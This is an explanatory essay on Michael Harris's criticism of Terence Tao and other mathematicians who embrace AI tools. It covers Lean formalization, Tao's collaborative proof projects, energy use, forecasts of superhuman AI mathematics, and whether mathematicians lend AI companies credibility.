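# Michael Harris on Terence Tao and other mathematicians who embrace AI tools

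## What does Terence Tao want from machines, and who is Michael Harris?

Terence Tao and Michael Harris are research mathematicians who have both written at length about artificial intelligence (AI) in mathematics, for different purposes. Tao, a professor at the University of California, Los Angeles, holds the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics. He experiments with AI assistants and proof-checking software, and he encourages other mathematicians to do the same. Harris, a number theorist at Columbia University, writes a newsletter critical of the technology industry's role in mathematics. He discusses Tao as part of his wider objections to the companies that build AI.

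### Harris and his newsletter

Harris, who comes from Philadelphia, wrote his doctoral thesis in 1977 under the number theorist Barry Mazur and taught in Paris before Columbia. He has spent most of his career on the Langlands program, a set of conjectures that connect the study of whole-number equations with the study of highly symmetric functions. Once mathematicians prove one of these connections, they can use tools from the study of the functions to work on problems about equations. With Laurent Clozel, Nicholas Shepherd-Barron and Richard Taylor, for example, Harris proved many cases of the Sato–Tate conjecture, which describes how the number of solutions of a cubic equation modulo a prime varies from prime to prime.

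He also wrote *Mathematics without Apologies*, where he spends many pages on the claim that mathematics is "useful" and on how seldom the people who make it ask from whose point of view. He brings the same suspicion to *Silicon Reckoner*, which he describes as "an opinionated newsletter about the implications of mechanization of mathematics". In its opening post, *zeroth day*, Harris (2021) called himself unqualified to say whether AI is really intelligent and asked instead what the AI project would do to pure mathematics.

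Harris observed that almost everything mathematicians had written about mechanization presented it as a way to make mathematics better at reaching its goals. He objected that a change as large as the promoters promise would alter the goals too. The meaning of "mathematics" would change, so there would be no fixed standard for "better". One can still ask whether mechanization is a good thing, but the answer has to draw on something outside present-day mathematics, such as human flourishing. The argument is strongest against anyone who treats producing correct theorems as the obvious purpose of the subject. It is weaker against a mathematician who states the purposes first and then asks which machines serve them, as Tao was trying to do by 2026.

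Harris has "no problem" with the belief that mechanization is part of the future of mathematics, but he resists going from there to the belief that it *is* the future. In the same post, he promises never to declare that something "is not mathematics" and to present the views he opposes in their strongest form.

Harris writes mainly about ownership. In *Replies to my fan mail*, he denied that he was expressing fear and said his concern was "the accumulation of power" by those who invest most in AI. His 2025 posts in *Silicon Reckoner* include "Mechanization of mathematics: who decides?" and "A Silicon Valley plan to 'fix' universities". In *"there's this like massive exogenous force" haunting mathematics*, Harris (2026) agreed with every charge in a list he took from the science-fiction writer Ted Chiang: AI companies build their models on stolen intellectual property and exploited labour,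 waste natural resources, spread misinformation, deskill workers, stunt students and concentrate power to a degree unhealthy for democracy.

Human extinction is not on the list, and Harris treats talk of it as the AI industry's own obsession. His June 2026 post opens with Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, reading *Goldilocks and the Three Bears* to somebody's children. In Altman's telling, Papa Bear's bed is too hard, meaning that regulation is too strict and China will win the race to human-level AI. Mama Bear's bed is too soft, meaning that regulation is too weak and AI will wipe out humanity. The children panic, and the story is no longer about self-indulgence. Harris's immediate target was the press, which had read fear into the Leiden Declaration, a statement on AI and mathematics that he had helped to write. He objects that talk of extinction changes the subject from what companies are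 doing now to what their products might do one day, though he gives no argument that the danger is small.

### Formalization, Lean and language models

Mathematicians ordinarily write a proof as an essay for other experts, leaving out steps that a trained reader can supply. Formalization means rewriting the argument in a formal language so that a computer can check every step. The program that does the checking is a proof assistant, and the one most mathematicians now use is Lean. Take the statement that adding two whole numbers in either order gives the same result. In Lean it can look like this:

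```
theorem swap (a b : Nat) : a + b = b + a := Nat.add_comm a b
```

"Swap" is the theorem's name. The first bracket declares that *a* and *b* are natural numbers (0, 1, 2 and so on). The statement follows the next colon, and the proof follows the sign `:=`. Here the proof cites a fact from Lean's library. Changing both plus signs to minus signs makes the statement false, so no complete proof of it will compile. An author who hasn't found a proof yet can write `sorry` in its place, and Lean will flag the gap but let the work continue.

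Real proofs are much harder to convert, often at points where a human reader would see nothing to prove. In *Machine assisted proof*, which the *Notices of the American Mathematical Society* printed in January 2025, Tao (2024) gave the example of combining three sets *A*, *B* and *C* into triples. One can pair *A* with *B* and then add *C*, or pair *B* with *C* first. Mathematicians treat the results as the same object, but in most formal systems they are different, so someone has to prove that they correspond.

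Lean also cannot check whether the formal statement is the one its author meant. Fermat's Last Theorem is the claim that *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ = *c*ⁿ has no solutions in natural numbers when *n* is greater than 2. If "natural numbers" includes zero, as it does in Lean, then *a* = 0 and *b* = *c* = 1 is a solution, and a program could produce a valid proof that the theorem is false. Klowden and Tao (2026) use this example in *Mathematical methods and human thought in the age of AI* to explain why people must still read the statements even when a machine has checked the proofs.

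A large language model (LLM), such as ChatGPT or Claude, works differently. Its developers train it on a vast body of text to predict the next word, and it builds an answer by making such predictions repeatedly. The result may be plausible nonsense. In his *Notices* article, Tao describes how GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, gave 120 as the value of 7 × 4 + 8 × 8 and then justified it with steps that led to the correct answer, 92. AI systems have improved since then. In *Mathematics in the age of AI*, Tao (2026) cites a controlled trial of four AI systems, using models open to the public in May 2026, on ten research problems whose solutions had never appeared online. Expert referees accepted at least one solution to seven of the ten problems, and the computing cost tens to hundreds of dollars per problem.

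### Tao's case for machine-assisted proof

Tao was interested in machines years before these models existed. According to Quanta Magazine's *How Terry Tao Became an Evangelist for AI in Math* (2026), he predicted on a 2014 panel that mathematicians would one day work in groups of hundreds and that computers might check the results in place of referees. The other panellists were incredulous. The article remarks that few people seemed better suited to working alone than Tao, who began calculus at seven.

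The *Notices* article gives the case in full, and begins by presenting machine assistance as an ordinary part of mathematics. Legendre and Gauss guessed the prime number theorem, which describes how primes thin out among large numbers, from tables that human computers had compiled. In the 1920s Hendrik Lorentz assembled a team of human computers to model the flow of water around a Dutch dam. Software can now settle questions of logic far beyond hand calculation. One such question concerns Pythagorean triples, which are sets of whole numbers with *a*² + *b*² = *c*², such as 3, 4 and 5. The numbers from 1 to 7,824 can be split into two groups so that neither contains a triple, but the numbers from 1 to 7,825 cannot. The proof took four years of processor time and filled 200 terabytes.

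Machine learning can also help mathematicians find patterns worth proving. Tao's best example comes from knot theory. Davies, Juhász, Lackenby and Tomasev trained a neural network on nearly two million knots, plus a million randomly generated ones, to predict a whole number called the signature from about two dozen measurements of the geometry around the knot. The predictions were good but came with no explanation, so the team measured how much each input affected them and found that only three mattered. They plotted those three, guessed a formula, disproved it with further computation, amended it and proved the new version themselves.

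Tao is most interested in combining tools so that one compensates for another's weakness. An LLM can take over some of the tedium of formalization by drafting a formal proof, and a proof assistant can reject invalid steps. In 2024 he expected this combination to yield "a valuable assistant", which he contrasted with the science-fiction picture of a machine that solves hard problems by itself. He estimated that writing a correct formal proof took about twenty times as much work as writing an ordinary one, and saw no fundamental obstacle to bringing that ratio below one. By March 2026, Klowden and Tao estimated the ratio at five to ten.

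Tao's argument about collaboration does not depend on how clever the models get. A traditional paper rarely has more than about five authors, partly because each has to trust and check what the others did. A proof assistant removes most of that burden. If a stranger sends in a proof of a lemma, a small result needed for the main theorem, the organisers have to make sure that the statement is the right one. They don't have to know the stranger or follow the argument, because the software checks the proof. Tao therefore imagines teams as large as those in the experimental sciences, with some members managing the project and others working on one component without the expertise to understand the whole. Some of Harris's objections to the article are aimed at this division of labour.

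### One theorem in three weeks

Tao had already run such a project, on the polynomial Freiman–Ruzsa (PFR) conjecture. Imre Ruzsa published the conjecture in 1999 with full credit to Katalin Marton, according to Quanta Magazine's *A Team of Math Proves a Critical Link Between Addition and Sets* (2023). It concerns strings of *n* zeros and ones, which are added position by position with the rule 1 + 1 = 0. If *A* is a non-empty collection of these strings, *A* + *A* is the collection of all sums of two members of *A*. For a typical *A*, the sums far outnumber the members. The project's repository, *The Polynomial Freiman-Ruzsa Conjecture*, states the theorem that if *A* + *A* is at most *K* times as large as *A*, then at most 2*K*¹² shifted copies of one subspace *H* cover *A*, where *H* is no larger than *A*. A subspace is a collection that contains all its own sums, so a collection with few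 sums must lie close to a perfectly regular one. "Polynomial" refers to the bound, which grows only as a power of *K*.

Tao, Timothy Gowers, Ben Green and Freddie Manners proved this in a 33-page paper in November 2023. Within days Tao set out to formalize it. The first step was a blueprint, which broke the proof into small lemmas written in ordinary mathematical language and recorded which lemmas depended on which. Software links each entry to its Lean counterpart and colours a chart as the pieces are finished. Yaël Dillies had the code base running within 48 hours. Tao then posted lists of open tasks in an online forum, where volunteers claimed them and wrote Lean proofs of the lemmas. An automatic check recompiled the project whenever someone submitted code, so contributors could catch and repair any damage to other files.

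On 5 December, about three weeks after the start, Lean accepted the main theorem with no `sorry` left. Tao (2023), in *Project completed! Thoughts and reflections?*, estimated that he had written about 5 per cent of the code. He spent most of his time on the blueprint and on coordinating some twenty people, several of them from outside the field. The mathematically interesting parts went through fairly easily, but "obvious" facts about independent random variables delayed the end of the project. Rémy Degenne thought none of the more than 5,000 lines he contributed touched the main part of the paper; they all dealt with background on entropy. The formalization found only minor typos in the original paper.

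Other participants saw reasons not to generalise from those three weeks, impressive as they were. Johan Commelin pointed out that a famous team and a famous conjecture had attracted unusual help, and that nobody yet knew how departments would credit such work when hiring. Kevin Buzzard noted that combinatorics sits relatively close to the axioms, whereas a new paper in algebraic number theory, Harris's field, may rest on thousands of pages of earlier machinery, some of it due to Langlands. A comparable project there would have taken far longer than Tao's, at least with the methods of 2023.

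The PFR volunteers had a finished proof to translate, but in September 2024 Tao launched the Equational Theories Project to see whether the same methods could produce new mathematics. Bolan, Breitner and colleagues (2025), in *The Equational Theories Project*, studied the 4,694 simplest laws that an operation on a set can obey, such as the commutative law, *x* ◇ *y* = *y* ◇ *x*. For each ordered pair of laws, they asked whether the first implies the second. For instance, the commutative law does not imply the associative one, because averaging two numbers is commutative but not associative. The average of 0 with the average of 0 and 4 is 1, while the average of 4 with the average of 0 and 0 is 2. By 14 April 2025 the group had answered all 22,028,942 of these questions.

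More than fifty people took part, many of them strangers to one another. One answer often settles others, so Lean checked only 10,657 implications and 586,925 refutations, and other programs derived the rest of the 22 million answers. Conventional automated provers and brute-force search handled most cases. Perhaps two dozen refutations needed delicate constructions of their own, and the hardest took several months and over 4,000 lines of Lean. The project is good evidence for Tao's claim about trust, but weaker evidence that big teams suit mathematics in general, because the organisers chose a problem that splits naturally into millions of independent pieces.

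### Understanding as the measure of success

By 2026 the focus of Tao's writing had shifted from what machines can do toward what mathematicians want. In a paper, he and Tanya Klowden, who studies art, call AI a natural continuation of earlier human tools and insist that its development stay centred on human needs. They observe that experienced mathematicians judge an argument partly by its "smell", which includes whether it has a strategy, where the hard part lies and what it suggests about other problems. An AI system trained only for formal correctness could produce "odorless" proofs that are valid but uninformative. For the medium term, they recommend using AI mainly to test and criticise human work, and to generate new work only to the extent that people or proof assistants can verify it.

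They also raise concerns that Harris would recognise. They compare the new technological elite with the railway barons of nineteenth-century America, ask who benefits from each use of AI, and propose smaller models run by their users as well as a large publicly funded one. Yet they think it is too late to undo the spread of AI, and that strict regulation now would mostly hurt good uses such as scientific research. When Harris asks "who decides?", he is asking whether to accept that it is too late.

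Tao offered a practical test of the idea in a keynote at Stanford in spring 2026. The Stanford Daily's *‘Like space aliens landing’* (2026) reports that he said the field now lacks "proof digestion," which means simplifying a proof, explaining it, and connecting it to earlier work and future directions. He said the right metric is whether someone can give a talk about the proof and take questions. He added that success means enabling people to think and understand more clearly, a standard he took from the geometer William Thurston, whose 1994 essay he quotes in *Mathematics in the age of AI*.

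In that essay, dated 18 August 2026, Tao turns the standard into a rule for publication. He writes that authors who cannot give a clear, expert-level talk on a result should not publish it, and that a proof no human can explain is incomplete even if a computer has verified it. Seven weeks later, OpenAI released 722 papers on 372 open problems in one day. Mathematicians around the world were still trying to digest them in November, according to *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026).

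## What does Harris accept and reject in Tao's case for machine-assisted proof?

Harris's *Terence Tao on Machine-Assisted Proofs* reviewed the *Notices* article in December 2024, a month before the Joint Mathematics Meetings in Seattle, whose official theme was AI. The American Mathematical Society publishes the *Notices* and was also the conference's main organiser. Harris doubted that the timing was a coincidence.

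Harris accepts much of Tao's article. He writes that Tao makes "a pretty good case" and made a better one in a public lecture at the Science Museum in London the previous July. He adds that the article "can hardly be accused of subordination to a corporate mindset".

Harris also does not dispute what Tao says about machine learning. In one of Tao's examples, mathematicians want to know whether the equations of fluid flow allow a smooth flow to develop infinite speeds in a finite time. A very accurate approximate solution helps because mathematicians can sometimes prove that an exact solution lies close by. Wang, Lai, Gómez-Serrano and Buckmaster trained a neural network to find such an approximation by penalising it for departing from the equations. Tao noted that two other researchers settled the same case at about the same time with more traditional numerical methods, but he still thought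 the approach had great potential. Harris says he has no reason to doubt it. He was a little disconcerted, though, that Tao imagined explaining a theorem to an AI "who" would then formalize it.

Harris writes about what Tao left out. A ten-page survey leaves out nearly everything, so an omission matters only if the missing material would have changed one of Tao's conclusions.

### Technology without owners

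Papers on differential equations often contain pages of calculation to show that some integral stays below some bound. Tao hoped that a future AI tool could find the best bound by itself. He wrote that he saw "no reason why this sort of automation will not be achievable" as "technology advances". Harris objects that Tao makes the technology sound like a self-driving tank or bulldozer. He says people in boardrooms and laboratories decide where it goes, with money from venture capitalists and government contracts, and that they want an enormous return on investment and a good position in a future automated arms race. He argues that mathematicians must stop talking as Tao does if they hope to preserve the values of their profession.

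The objection applies to Tao's prediction about what mathematicians would be able to use, because company decisions had a large effect on that. It doesn't apply to the claim that such a tool is technically possible, which doesn't depend on who pays. Scientific American reported in September 2026 that AI companies had fixated on mathematics for more than a year because its objectivity suits their goal of building superhuman intelligence. If they had picked another field, the tools Tao predicted might have taken much longer to arrive.

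Harris overstates Tao's silence. Near the end of the article, Tao warns that some experiments will be hard to scale up because they rely on "extremely computationally intensive (and often proprietary) AI models". Harris himself reports that Tao said in London that private industry had "orders of magnitude more resources" and that academics could not compete in building the biggest models. Tao treated this as a practical limit, and Harris was disappointed that he didn't ask how society might be organised so that academics could compete.

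Harris was still making this complaint in August 2026, in *Mathematics is not rational, really!*, which describes the discussions of AI at that summer's International Congress of Mathematicians in Philadelphia, where Tao gave a public lecture and joined a panel. Harris was frustrated that the speakers treated AI as a natural phenomenon and not as the product of decisions by "a tiny caste of extremely rich, powerful, and increasingly dangerous individuals". The Simons Foundation's *Fields Medalist Terence Tao on Artificial Intelligence and Why We Do Math* (2026) shows that Tao had by then taken up the field's goals and values, but one can discuss those without addressing who owns the machines.

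### "Project managers"

Tao called the people who would draw up the blueprint for a large collaboration "project managers". Harris thinks the choice is telling, since Tao could have written orchestra conductor, impresario, choreographer or team leader. Harris asked Perplexity, an AI search service, where people mostly use the term, and it listed corporate business, construction, IT and healthcare. He adds that in London Tao openly drew the comparison with software development and said that the manager need not be a technical expert but should be a good "people person".

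This is weak evidence of corporate values. Tao said his models were the other sciences and software engineering, and volunteers write a lot of software. Harris's own experience also weakens the point. When he led the automorphic forms group in Paris, his official title was *chef d'équipe*, or "team boss", in a public administration that he calls no less hierarchical than a corporation. If so, companies aren't the only hierarchical organizations, and a job title doesn't show whose interests the job serves. It would be more useful to know whether the manager can assign work, dismiss people or own the result. On the PFR project, Tao wrote much of the plan, but the volunteers picked their own tasks.

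Tao's later remarks support Harris's argument more than the job title does. In a summary of Tao's views from March 2026, OpenAI (2026) reports that he expects routine problem-solving to require little effort with AI, so that mathematicians will be valued more for picking good problems, organising the work and verifying the results. Those are largely a manager's skills, and company-owned systems would do much of the work being managed. Tao also hopes for broader collaboration and more leadership from junior mathematicians. Even so, "project manager" now looks like a fair description of the job he foresaw, and probably a more accurate one than "choreographer".

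### De Prony's calculators and Tao's volunteers

In London, Tao several times used the phrase "big math" to mean research by large teams that divide the labour. He regretted that mathematics lacks the big projects of the other sciences, and blamed the problem of trust among co-authors. He said formalization could separate "high level conceptual skill" from "low level technical skill", so that people without advanced training could take part, and compared this to citizen science in biology and astronomy. Oxford Mathematics (2024), which organised the lecture, reported his view that AI might bring more mathematicians into the subject, "some of them not even professionals".

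Harris thinks the history of automation suggests something less cheerful. The French engineer Gaspard de Prony produced tables of logarithms with a hierarchy of human calculators, in which the many workers at the bottom spent their time adding and subtracting. De Prony marvelled that the sheets with the fewest errors came from the workers of most limited intelligence, who had "an automatic existence, so to speak". Charles Babbage, who designed early calculating machines, liked to repeat the remark. Harris takes the quotation from the historian Lorraine Daston. He also cites Matteo Pasquinelli's *The Eye of the Master*, which describes automation as a largely successful effort to move control of production from the people who operate machines to the people who own them.

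The comparison fits Tao's projects badly. De Prony's calculators did the sums they were given. The PFR volunteers chose lemmas from a public list, could leave at any time, and had to work out each proof in a language that a computer could check for mistakes. Limited intelligence would not have helped them. The computer did the routine checking, whereas de Prony had to use people for routine work.

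Harris has a better case about what might have come next, because work that people enjoy as a hobby can change once their careers depend on it. When the moderator in London pointed out that professional incentives discourage this division of labour, Tao answered that funders would need new ways to credit each person's share in a very large project. A young mathematician whose next grant depended on how many lemmas they completed would be a little more like de Prony's workers.

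AI systems have since taken over much of the work at the bottom of the pyramid. In the article, Tao cited Kevin Buzzard's estimate that formalizing the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem would take at least five years. An internal Anthropic model did it in 11 days, according to *数学要“毕业”了，xAI联创宣判* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology outlet 新智元. That leaves less room for a deskilled workforce, but also less for the volunteers Tao wanted to recruit. Some outsiders have found another way to contribute. VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) describes a 16-year-old high school student who solved conjectures in combinatorics with her own AI pipeline, run from a laptop. Tao was right that amateurs could contribute, though she did so by working with AI rather than with other people.

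### Energy ratings and small models

Harris's remaining objection is environmental. He says that Tao's only allusion to the subject in London was to call current models "energy-intensive", and that Tao's article doesn't mention it. Harris is right about the article, whose phrase about "computationally intensive" models concerns whether a method can scale. He recommends Kate Crawford's book *Atlas of AI* to anyone who wants to learn about the damage. If he edited the *Notices* or oversaw grant applications at the US National Science Foundation, he would require proposals to mechanize mathematics to carry energy ratings, like new appliances or buildings in New York City, as well as ratings for carbon and water. He thinks this would be much more useful than requiring authors to formalize their research articles.

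Some ratings would be easy to produce. The Pythagorean triples proof in Tao's article took four years of processor time. If the processor drew 100 watts, it used about 3,500 kilowatt-hours, roughly a third of what an average American household uses in a year. A team that checks proofs on its own computers could make the same calculation, but it is harder for a team that uses a commercial LLM. In an episode of *Scaling Laws*, a podcast Lawfare carries, the guests explain why it is difficult to work out how much energy even a single ChatGPT query uses. Applicants would have to ask the company, so the ratings would be least reliable for the systems that Harris most wants to measure.

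A rule about grants would also miss the biggest projects. OpenAI used around 10,000 agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision) to attack the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about whether the equations of fluid flow can break down. They found a proof within 88 hours, according to Semafor's *OpenAI agents find proof to $1 million Millennium Prize Problem* (2026). If every agent ran the whole time, they worked for a total of 880,000 hours, which would take one agent about a century. It would be reasonable to ask how much electricity this took, but a company that pays for its own research doesn't have to answer that in a grant application.

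The energy question is also where Harris and Tao come closest to agreeing. Harris quotes Tao as calling, in London, for research into "more lightweight models" that could run on a computer in a laboratory, and as saying that public funding could be "quite useful" for this. Tao was speaking in a lecture series supported by XTX Markets, a trading firm, according to Oxford Mathematics' *The Potential for AI in Science and Mathematics* (2024). Harris took Tao's comments as a hint that mathematicians could recover control of the technology for their own purposes, and he ended his post by applying the remark about public funding to the energy ratings.

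Harris and Tao agree on small models as a way to reduce both energy use and dependence on companies, though neither is in a position to supply them. Thompson argues in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* that if only big models have advanced capabilities, a few companies or countries will dominate, with high financial costs and serious environmental harm. If small models have them too, he expects the technology to spread widely and its environmental footprint to shrink, although cybercriminals will also get better tools. The Navier–Stokes proof fits the first scenario, since it came from a system that OpenAI had not released.

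### Formalizing mathematics and checking software

Harris and Tao agree much less about formalization. Harris wrote in August 2026 that formalizing mathematical research is "(almost always) stultifying and a waste of time". He had been wondering whether to stipulate in his future articles that nobody may formalize them. He knew he couldn't enforce this, but he wanted to show that human decisions about the future of mathematics are at least conceivable.

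He put the idea to Thomas Hales at the Philadelphia congress, and Hales had good reason to disagree. In 1998 Hales and Samuel Ferguson had proved the Kepler conjecture, on the densest way to pack equal spheres, and Hales then spent eleven years formalizing the proof with 21 collaborators. He called the plan irresponsible and suggested that industry would eventually take the example as permission to build bridges that collapse and aeroplanes that crash. Hales later explained that he hadn't meant literal bridges and aeroplanes, and pointed to notorious software bugs that had caused catastrophes or could have.

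Harris replies that he fully understands the importance of formalization for checking software, and has said so more than once. So the dispute is about whether refusing it in pure mathematics would weaken it elsewhere. Hales didn't have time to give the steps of his argument. Refusal might matter because formalization projects in Lean, as Tao notes, add basic results to a shared library, and people checking software might use the same results and tools. But one number theorist's refusal would hardly damage that library.

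Harris's counter-argument has a similar weakness. He finds Hales's prospect "exceedingly remote", but is "thoroughly convinced" that the future of formalized mathematics lies with autonomous weapons and reliable mass surveillance. If a formal proof about the Langlands program is too far from engineering to make an aeroplane safer, it is hard to see how it would make a drone more dangerous. Harris could answer that the tools matter more than any one theorem, but Hales could defend his own prospect in the same way.

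The charge that formalization wastes time was more persuasive when people had to write every line. It is weaker now that a model can formalize Fermat's Last Theorem in less than two weeks, and weaker still for proofs that machines produce themselves. Defector's *If AI Can Kill Math, Can It Kill Something More Important?* (2026) recounts that in November 2026 outsiders confirmed the AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis from its Lean code while mathematicians were only starting to understand it. The charge that formalization is "stultifying" is harder to refute, because a proof can be checked without anybody learning why the theorem is true.

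### Szegedy's forecast

Other critics thought Tao was too cautious. Harris quotes a Twitter user who called the January 2025 article out of date before January had arrived. He also quotes Christian Szegedy, a computer scientist who left Google to help found Elon Musk's xAI. Szegedy, who had talked with Tao at length, called him forward-looking but "out of touch" with what was coming.

In 2019 Szegedy argued that AI could reach superhuman ability in mathematics by learning to translate human proofs into formal ones. His target was 2029, according to 新智元. In 2024 he moved it to 2026, and while discussing a bet in February 2024 he named June 2026. Harris wrote that the timeline "may be dismissed as the ravings of a megalomaniac", then added that the megalomania really reflected Musk's.

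The dismissal was a mistake, though many well-informed people also expected slower progress. In *Nature* on 21 May 2026, Castelvecchi (2026) quoted Thang Luong of Google DeepMind, who hoped that AI and mathematicians might jointly win a Fields Medal "by 2030". An OpenAI model disproved the unit distance conjecture the same month. In July, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic used Claude to refute the Jacobian conjecture of 1939. The conjecture says that a polynomial map can be undone if its Jacobian determinant, a measure of local stretching, is the same non-zero number everywhere. In the counterexample, the determinant is always −2, but three different points map to the same point. Buzzard told Fortune (2026) that the result showed the potential of language models to "eventually" reach Szegedy's "supermathematician".

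Be Giant's *Why this prof bet against AI’s math skills* (2026) reports that by August the Toronto mathematician Daniel Litt had conceded a bet against AI writing a paper worthy of a prestigious journal. Timothy Gowers had written that even without further progress it would probably become "very difficult for humans to compete with AI at solving mathematical problems" (quoted in Allison's *As mathematicians grapple with AI, divisions are multiplying*, 2026). The Fermat formalization and the Navier–Stokes proof followed in September, so close together that Baker, in *Some late-night thoughts on AI and the future of research in mathematics* (2026), wondered what the next week's breakthrough would be. Tao had described the Navier–Stokes problem as "out of reach" in 2024 and had called the idea of an AI that solves complex problems autonomously science fiction, and his impatient critics were right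 on both points.

Whether Szegedy's forecast came true in full depends on what a "superhuman AI mathematician" has to do. In *Superhuman math AI will plausibly arrive significantly before broad automation*, Jacob Hilton describes a "vastly superhuman" system that would take perhaps a couple of hours to prove or disprove anything a human mathematician could have settled in about ten years. A list of famous successes can't show that AI meets that standard, because it leaves out the failures. But AI did reach a superhuman level at solving selected hard problems in 2026, a few months after Szegedy's June date. VentureBeat observed in November that people still set the agenda, supplied initial strategies and interpreted the results.

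Sceptics take a risk if they rest their case on those remaining tasks. Aaronson (2026), in *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, complains of a "shell game" in which people deny ever having doubted AI's latest feat and demand the next one before they will reconsider. Szegedy (2026), in *Quo Vadis, Mathematics?*, says that anyone who thinks AI can't make conjectures, build theories or explain is describing "last spring's models". But he also puts AI in mathematics at roughly the stage of the Wright brothers' first flight, still primitive and "obscenely expensive".

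Harris's error about the date does little to weaken his objections, since none of them assumed that the machines would fail. Szegedy even concedes part of Harris's case. In the essay, he compares mathematicians to explorers in a jungle and AI companies to the builders of aeroplanes. Once flying is cheap, large corporations will survey the jungle for minerals and dig them up, and the explorers will protest that the companies are wrecking it. "They will be right, but it won't change much," Szegedy writes. Harris had objected that Tao's phrase "as technology advances" makes the future sound as if nobody were choosing it. That objection applies much more strongly to Szegedy's sentence.

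## Do mathematicians who work with AI companies lend them credibility?

In *Knowledge Collapse*, an essay that Boston Review published in June 2026, Harris theorizes that AI companies work on mathematics because solving a famous problem brings prestige, which attracts investment. Elsewhere he suggests, more tentatively, that companies rely on mathematicians to vouch for their models. If he is right, a mathematician who praises a company's proof helps it raise money, whether or not they mean to.

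### From trophy to investment

Harris's main example is the Riemann hypothesis, which was unproved when he wrote. It concerns the zeta function, ζ(*s*) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + ⋯, extended to complex values of *s*. Bernhard Riemann conjectured that, apart from some well-understood exceptions, the function equals zero only where the real part of *s* is ½. If he was right, the primes are about as random as they can be. The number of primes below *x* would then stray from the standard estimate by little more than the square root of *x*, much as the number of heads in *x* coin tosses strays from *x*/2.

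Harris says mathematicians care about the Riemann hypothesis because a pattern in the primes would need a reason, and they enjoy finding reasons. A company's motive is less obvious. Some people point to encryption, which uses primes, but Harris finds this "totally unconvincing", since computers have already confirmed the hypothesis far enough for any commercial purpose. The prize money can't be the attraction either, because the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for a proof and Google spent more than that on AI every ten minutes in 2025. Harris concludes that the companies want attention. He compares the hypothesis to the 2024 Nobel Prize that the head of Google DeepMind won for AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. Such a trophy, he argues, confers cultural capital, which "by a miraculous transmutation" becomes actual capital.

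Harris contrasts this with mathematics, which he describes as a gift economy. In his view, a proof, a diagram or a definition counts as mathematics only if people can share it freely, so the subject has no trade secrets and nobody can sell an understanding of it. He overstates the contrast a little, because mathematicians also exchange theorems for prestige, which universities reward with jobs. But a hiring committee can usually judge the theorem or ask somebody who can. Most people who buy shares in an AI company can't judge the mathematics, so it matters whom they trust.

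Harris offers little evidence that prestige attracts the investors. The start-up Harmonic has raised over a quarter of a billion dollars to build mathematical superintelligence, so some investors clearly pay for mathematics, but they may be paying for ability rather than prestige. Jim Portegies, who convened the group that wrote the Leiden Declaration, told the Dutch newspaper NRC that solving a problem is clever marketing, but that companies value mathematics mainly because training on it improves a model's general reasoning. If so, a good proof is evidence that the product works, and a mathematician who confirms the proof tells investors something true and relevant.

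Harris quotes Portegies approvingly in *"there's this like massive exogenous force" haunting mathematics*. At the end of the post, he writes that if the industry "has been relying on the word of mathematicians" to reassure investors, the declaration may turn out to matter most as "one more reason to be nervous". He presents this reliance only as a possibility and doesn't cite a prospectus or sales pitch that quotes a mathematician.

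### Nine mathematicians and a counterexample

The closest thing to such a pitch was OpenAI's announcement on 20 May 2026 that one of its unreleased models had disproved the unit distance conjecture. The company was preparing to sell shares to the public at the time.

In 1946 Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among *n* points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. Points spaced one unit apart along a line give *n* − 1 pairs, and a square grid gives about 2*n*. A rescaled grid gives more. On a grid of whole-number points, each point far enough from the edge has twelve others at distance exactly 5, because 3² + 4² = 5². Shrinking the grid by a factor of five puts those twelve one unit away, which makes about 6*n* pairs.

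Erdős used larger distances on larger grids and reached *n* to the power 1 + *c*/log log *n*, where *c* is a constant. The extra term in the exponent shrinks toward zero as *n* grows. He conjectured that no arrangement could keep the exponent above 1 by a fixed amount. OpenAI's model found arrangements that do so for infinitely many *n*, and Will Sawin of Princeton then showed that an exponent of 1.014 is possible.

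Erdős's grid consists of the numbers *a* + *bi*, where *a* and *b* are whole numbers and *i* is the square root of −1. The natural way to generalize it is to choose one richer number system and take larger and larger pieces of it. Sawin worked out that this only reproduces Erdős's bound, so anyone who tried it would have had little reason to continue. The model instead kept the size of the piece fixed, moved through a sequence of increasingly complicated number systems, and projected the points onto the plane. It used number theorists' existing methods for building such systems.

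OpenAI asked outside mathematicians to check the proof and solicited a companion paper, according to Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet*. In *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (2026), Alon, Bloom, Gowers and six colleagues simplified the argument and added personal comments. Gowers wrote that he would have recommended the result to the *Annals of Mathematics* "without any hesitation". Alon thought it "hard to overestimate the full potential impact" of AI on mathematical research.

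Several of the nine also had reservations. Gowers at first thought the conjecture had been proved, and spent an evening wondering whether it might soon be all over for mathematicians. He was relieved to learn the next morning that the result was a counterexample, which he could more easily imagine a machine finding without a major new idea. He added in parentheses that unless costs fell, solving many problems this way might be too expensive, "not to mention environmentally unfriendly". Melanie Matchett Wood warned that readers were seeing one success and none of the cases in which an AI's claimed proof was wrong.

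The model had probably used papers on number fields by Farshid Hajir, Christian Maire and Ravi Ramakrishna. Victor Wang asked whether the three had expected an AI to derive headline results from those papers, perhaps "with significant ensuing financial implications". He also wondered whether mathematicians who post their work freely online mean it to be free to AI as well. He wrote that the "implicit social contract between mathematicians and AI companies" deserved more attention, but declined to comment further on where AI was heading.

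In Silicon Reckoner's *About that Erdős problem*, Harris quotes these remarks by Wang, Wood and Gowers and adds, "That's all." He calls the episode a missed opportunity. In the same week, OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing to sell shares, graduating students booed the former Google chief Eric Schmidt, and President Trump put off regulation again. Harris thought nine eminent people with the world's attention should have joined the public argument, or at least shown that they were not "totally oblivious" to it. He doesn't accuse them of misjudging the mathematics or of writing to please OpenAI.

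This is a demanding standard for comments attached to a technical paper, and Wang came close to meeting it. But Alon's remark about potential impact is more about the future of a commercial technology than about points in the plane. When an author comments on that future, it is harder to rule out politics as off topic.

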